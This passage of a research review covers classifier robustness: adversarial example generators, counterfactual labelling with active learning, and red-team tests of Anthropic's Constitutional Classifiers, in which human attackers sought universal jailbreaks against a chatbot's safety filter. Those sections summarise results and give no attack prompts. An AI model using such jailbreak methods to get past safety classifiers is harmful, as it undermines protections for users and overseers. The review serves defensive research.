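| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
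| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE from ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE from human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on attacks from either of the two generators that had learned from human attacks improved the classifier in every round. Every other generator made it worse on round 1, and all but one made it worse on round 2. None of them lowered its score on round 3, so the team's summary that such methods reduce robustness is too strong for that round. But guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right, and most round 3 scores were no better than that. Even the best classifiers were wrong on more than half of the later attacks.

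The hate-speech results were weaker. The team measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one. Direct imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round that supplied the training attacks, but slightly lowered it on both later rounds. ICE raised AUC from 0.77 to 0.79 on the last round, a gain about as large as the standard error. Neither comparison included CAT-Gen, so its value against human attackers remains unknown.

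#### Wrong labels that still helped

Sinha and colleagues checked the labels of 100 ANLI examples from each of three generators. They judged 78% of ICE's labels correct, 51% of TextFooler's and 39% of direct imitation's. Yet direct imitation's examples improved the classifier, while TextFooler's mostly harmed it. TextFooler also fooled classifiers most often, with a success rate of 94% to 98%, compared with 76% to 88% for the other two. The researchers concluded that neither accurate labels nor a high success rate shows which generator will be most useful, and said they did not know why.

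The comparison shows that realistic attacks can be useful even when many of their labels are wrong. But three generators are too few to show that accurate labels don't matter. ICE had the cleanest labels and did best in two of the three rounds, and direct imitation might have done even better with corrected labels.

The approach still needs people to write attacks first. With 1,024 human attacks to learn from, direct imitation raised accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 to about 36%, but with 100 it made the classifier slightly worse on both. The new classifiers also lost some accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs. The biggest limitation is that people had already written the "future" attacks to fool other models, and nobody tried to fool the newly trained ones. An attacker who could see the new classifier's answers might find other weaknesses.

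### Classifiers that people attack live

At OpenAI, Beutel continued to work on automated red teaming, using AI to search for a system's weaknesses. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues used a language model to propose varied attack goals, then trained an attacker to pursue them, rewarding it for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

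Anthropic has since run the live test missing from the Google work, on classifiers that block dangerous requests to its chatbot Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with written rules about what is allowed and forbidden and had a language model write examples of both, so they knew each example's intended label before the text existed. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known attacks, assuming, as in CAT-Gen, that this would not change the labels. They also gave a language model descriptions of known attack techniques and asked it for new attacks, so people's methods shaped this training data too.

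An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. A revised version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked 95% of a set of machine-written attacks. Human attackers did better in a public challenge in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the work, reports that four of 339 entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

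In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later system that refused 0.05% of traffic. Attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the team's version of the older design, a rate that would predict about four in 198,000. The drop to one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

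These results suggest that training on machine-written text gives some protection against human attackers. They don't show how much of the protection comes from the synthetic attacks, because the tests with people compared whole systems. The newer system also judges each reply together with the question that prompted it and uses Claude's internal activity. The training data may include human attacks too. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by people whose attempts had never gone into training, which suggests that other people's attempts had.

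## How can altered text be labelled without people labelling all of it?

CAT-Gen gave every rewritten review the label of the original, but even a tiny edit can make that label wrong. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great". A classifier trained on the second sentence as a positive review learns a mistake. Having people label every altered sentence is expensive, so the team had them label about 100 and trained a second classifier on those to label 900 more.

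### How often does an edit change the label?

The counterfactuals come from Polyjuice, a program that Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built by training the language model GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences. A user can ask for one of eight kinds of edit and mark where in the sentence it should go. From "A dog is embraced by the woman", Polyjuice can add a negation ("A dog is not embraced by the woman"), change a quantity ("Three dogs are embraced") or swap a word ("attacked" for "embraced"). The other five kinds shuffle, replace, insert or delete phrases, or restructure the sentence. A filter removes results to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original.

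Polyjuice doesn't aim for any particular label, so people still have to label the counterfactuals it writes, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out. Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Copying the original labels instead would have mislabelled 37% to 60% of the counterfactuals, depending on the task. Random edits would probably change fewer labels, because for two of the tasks the team picked more originals whose labels were easy to flip.

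Labelling is also much quicker than writing. It took a median of 10 seconds per counterfactual, or about 36 seconds of work for each one that passed quality checks. At 36 seconds each, 900 labels take nine hours and cost about $90 at the wages Wu and colleagues paid. An automatic labeller therefore saves little in an experiment of this size, but it becomes valuable for much larger collections if it stays accurate on them.

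### Training a classifier to label the rest

The second classifier, or pairwise classifier, sees the original text x, its known label y and the altered text x′, and predicts the new label:

$$y' = h(x, x', y)$$

Altered text can be easier to label alongside the original than alone. If the labeller has the sentence "This movie is full of grace" and its positive label, it only has to determine how changing "grace" to "mistakes" affects that label.

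A "classifier-aware" version also sees what the main classifier f predicts for both texts:

$$y' = h\bigl(x, x', y, f(x), f(x')\bigr)$$

The labeller can then learn where f tends to be wrong. For example, if f labels every review containing "amazing" as positive, the labeller can learn to reject that label when the edit has added "supposed to be".

#### Choosing what people should label

Some counterfactuals teach the labeller more than others. To find them, Balashankar and colleagues used BALD, a standard measure from active learning, the practice of choosing which examples people should label. The labeller predicts the label of the same text T times, each time with different, randomly chosen parts of its network switched off. If p<sub>t</sub> is the prediction on run t, and H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all labels are equally likely), the usual way to calculate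 the score is

$$H\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t].$$

If every run gives "positive" a probability of 50%, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, because the runs agree, even though each is uncertain. If half the runs give 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but each run is confident and the score is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. The formula therefore gives higher scores to texts where a human label could settle a disagreement between runs than to texts that are simply unclear.

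One version of the method picks high-scoring texts from an existing pool. The full method also retrains Polyjuice to write more such texts. The main classifier trains first on ordinary data and then on all 1,000 counterfactuals, 100 of which people have labelled.

### Most of the gain came from 100 human labels

The team tested this on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and on pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. Both classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The table gives error rates on SST-2 counterfactuals that the team kept out of training. The last column is a simple average over the eight kinds of edit. The row without active sampling comes from an earlier draft, *Improving Robustness through Pairwise Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022).

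| Counterfactuals used in training | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.12% | 19.2% |
| 100 human labels, 900 assumed labels | 14.62% | 7.3% |
| 100 human labels, 900 labels from the main classifier | 12.96% | 6.9% |
| 100 human labels only | 4.53% | 5.0% |
| 100 human labels, 900 from the classifier-aware labeller | 3.20% | 2.6% |
| The same, with active sampling (full method) | 2.20% | 1.9% |

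The 100 human-labelled examples alone gave about 86% of the full method's improvement on negation, and 82% on average. Adding 900 examples with assumed labels made the classifier worse on seven of the eight kinds of edit. This is good evidence that bad labels do harm, because the training data included the human-labelled examples in both cases.

It's not clear exactly what the 14.62% measures, though. According to the final paper, the "assumed" labels flip for negations and stay the same for every other edit. The draft reports the same number but says that all labels stay the same.

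With the pairwise labeller, the results came close to those from 1,000 human labels on both tasks. Having people label more than 10% of the counterfactuals made no significant difference.

#### Edits that the classifier has never seen

Balashankar and colleagues also left out one kind of edit at a time. When the labeller was trained without negations but still labelled them for the main classifier, the error on negation was 2.54%, barely above the 2.20% of the full method. The labeller could apply what it had learned from other edits. When neither classifier was trained on negations, the error rose to 11.17%, still well below 19.12%, but most of the protection was lost.

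The 11.17% may not describe the full method, because all eight error rates in this test match those the draft gives for the version without active sampling. In the draft, the simpler labeller, which doesn't see the main classifier's predictions, did better on negation, with an error of 7.02%.

### Reviews from other sources

A tougher test is whether training on altered film reviews helps with other kinds of text. SemEval, in the last column, is a collection of Twitter posts. These are error rates, in per cent:

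| Counterfactuals used in training | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Assumed labels | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Classifier-aware labeller, no active sampling | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Active sampling from an existing pool | 9.2 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Full method | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Trained on data from the same source | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

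The full method did nearly as well as training on reviews from the same source. Picking better examples from the pool helped only on Amazon, so most of the benefit of active sampling seems to come from writing new ones. But the comparison didn't include the classifier trained on only the 100 human labels, which achieved most of the improvement in the earlier test. Without it, we can't tell how much the automatic labels contributed here.

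The abstract understates these results. It gives a 14–21% reduction in errors on six outside datasets, but the reductions in the paper's table range from 22% to 36%. The abstract of the 2022 draft gives the same 14–21% for three datasets, which roughly fits the older results (14%, 17% and 22%), so Balashankar and colleagues probably forgot to update it. The figure remains in the version published in the Findings of EMNLP. The ACL Anthology lists that version as *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, although the PDF has the old title.

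Some of the other error rates may come from experiments that Wu and colleagues had reported two years earlier. Four of the six rates for the classifier without counterfactuals exactly match those of Wu's baseline. Three of the rates for the labeller without active sampling also match those of Wu's classifier, which was trained on 2,000 human-labelled counterfactuals.

On ordinary IMDB reviews, the two papers' results conflict. Wu's 2,000 human labels barely changed the error (9.2% before, 9.4% after), while 100 human labels and 900 automatic ones apparently reduced it to 7.2%. It would be odd for automatic labels to beat human ones on the same kind of data, so a difference in training may explain part of the gain.

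### Do the test sentences measure sentiment?

Balashankar and colleagues give two sample items from their sentiment data: "A dog is embraced by the dog", labelled positive, and "A dog is not embraced by the dog", labelled negative. Neither is a film review or expresses an opinion. They look like garbled copies of the sentence that Wu and colleagues used to demonstrate Polyjuice, so they may be careless illustrations rather than real test items. If the data contains many sentences like these, a classifier could score well by learning that "not" means negative.

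The error rates give some reason to worry. After training, the classifier got only about 2% of the altered sentences wrong, while a RoBERTa sentiment classifier in Wu's experiments got about 6% of the unaltered sentences wrong. Altered sentences shouldn't be easier to classify than real ones unless the edits follow patterns that a model can learn. Wu's workers also labelled three versions of each original at a time, so versions of the same sentence may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

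Raters thought that 78% of a sample of Polyjuice's film-review sentences were probably written by a native speaker, and the workers who labelled the counterfactuals could reject any that weren't fluent. But the full method generates new sentences, and Balashankar and colleagues say they did not investigate the quality of the counterfactuals. They warn that active generation may produce ungrammatical or meaningless text, and that the automatic labels may drift from the true ones because the method doesn't filter out low-confidence labels. All the tests were in English, and a new language would need its own human labels.

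The group also tried the labeller on CheckList, a separate collection of tests for language classifiers. It did not do significantly better there than using the human-labelled examples alone.

### Writing the label into a template

In an earlier paper from the group, *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (2021), Balashankar, Wang and colleagues avoided labelling examples one by one. They returned to toxic comments and identity words, and argued that making a classifier ignore identity words isn't enough if those words tend to occur with something else that matters, such as whether a comment attacks a group or describes an attack on it. For example, human raters called "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" toxic, but not "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists". Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, classified both as toxic.

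The team used templates to produce 130,721 sentences that varied the identity group and the intent separately. A template's author knows which changes should affect the label, so nobody has to label the sentences. Training then penalised the model for changing its score when only the identity changed, as in the work by Garg and colleagues. It also rewarded the model for changing its score when a change of intent altered the label.

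On real comments, this raised overall AUC by only 0.52%, but by 6.98% for comments that mentioned Black people. The gains were also statistically significant for comments about men, Jews and Muslims. But the new model did worse than one trained only to ignore identity on attacks aimed at women, LGBT people and disabled people. Templates give reliable labels only for distinctions someone thought of in advance.

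### Borrowing labels from older safety rules

Companies that moderate text often have to enforce a new rule before they have many examples of violations. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) assumed that a company has just five. The team found the 100 most similar examples in the data for existing rules and reused their human labels. They trained PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, on all 105 examples by prompt tuning, which adjusts only about 50,000 numbers attached to the model's input.

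In one test the team treated threats as the new rule. AUC was 0.71 for a model trained on the other rules, 0.76 after prompt tuning on five examples, and 0.91 with the 100 similar examples added. In a separate task that asked for moral judgements on a five-point scale, 100 randomly chosen examples barely helped, so the similarity matters. Even the best F1 score on that task, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was low, at under 40%.

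The rules treated as new also overlapped with the old ones. The labels "toxic" and "obscene", for example, had a correlation of 0.68. For a rule against something unfamiliar, there would be fewer related rules to draw on.

### Is a separate labeller still needed?

Language models can now write counterfactuals and label them. Beutel's group was already using one to write them in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022), which compared the model's output with Polyjuice's. Some of the Polyjuice sentences contained leftover placeholder words.

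One approach is to choose the label first and ask a model to write text that matches it, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. But the text doesn't always fit the label, as Sinha and colleagues found with their two generators. Those generators used a much weaker model than today's, but edits meant to flip a label can still be too small to change it.

The other approach is to show a language model the original, its label and the altered text, and ask for the new label. This does the same job as the pairwise classifier without first training on 100 examples. Balashankar and colleagues did not use a language model prompted this way as a baseline, so their results don't show which would be more accurate. A specially trained labeller is probably no longer necessary for a familiar task like sentiment. It may still be worth training one to label millions of texts cheaply, or to apply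 a policy whose distinctions are hard to explain in a prompt.

Either way, someone has to check a sample of the labels, and choosing that sample well still matters. Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2025) also combine counterfactuals with active learning in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*. They argue that having people label only existing examples may do little to help a model generalise.
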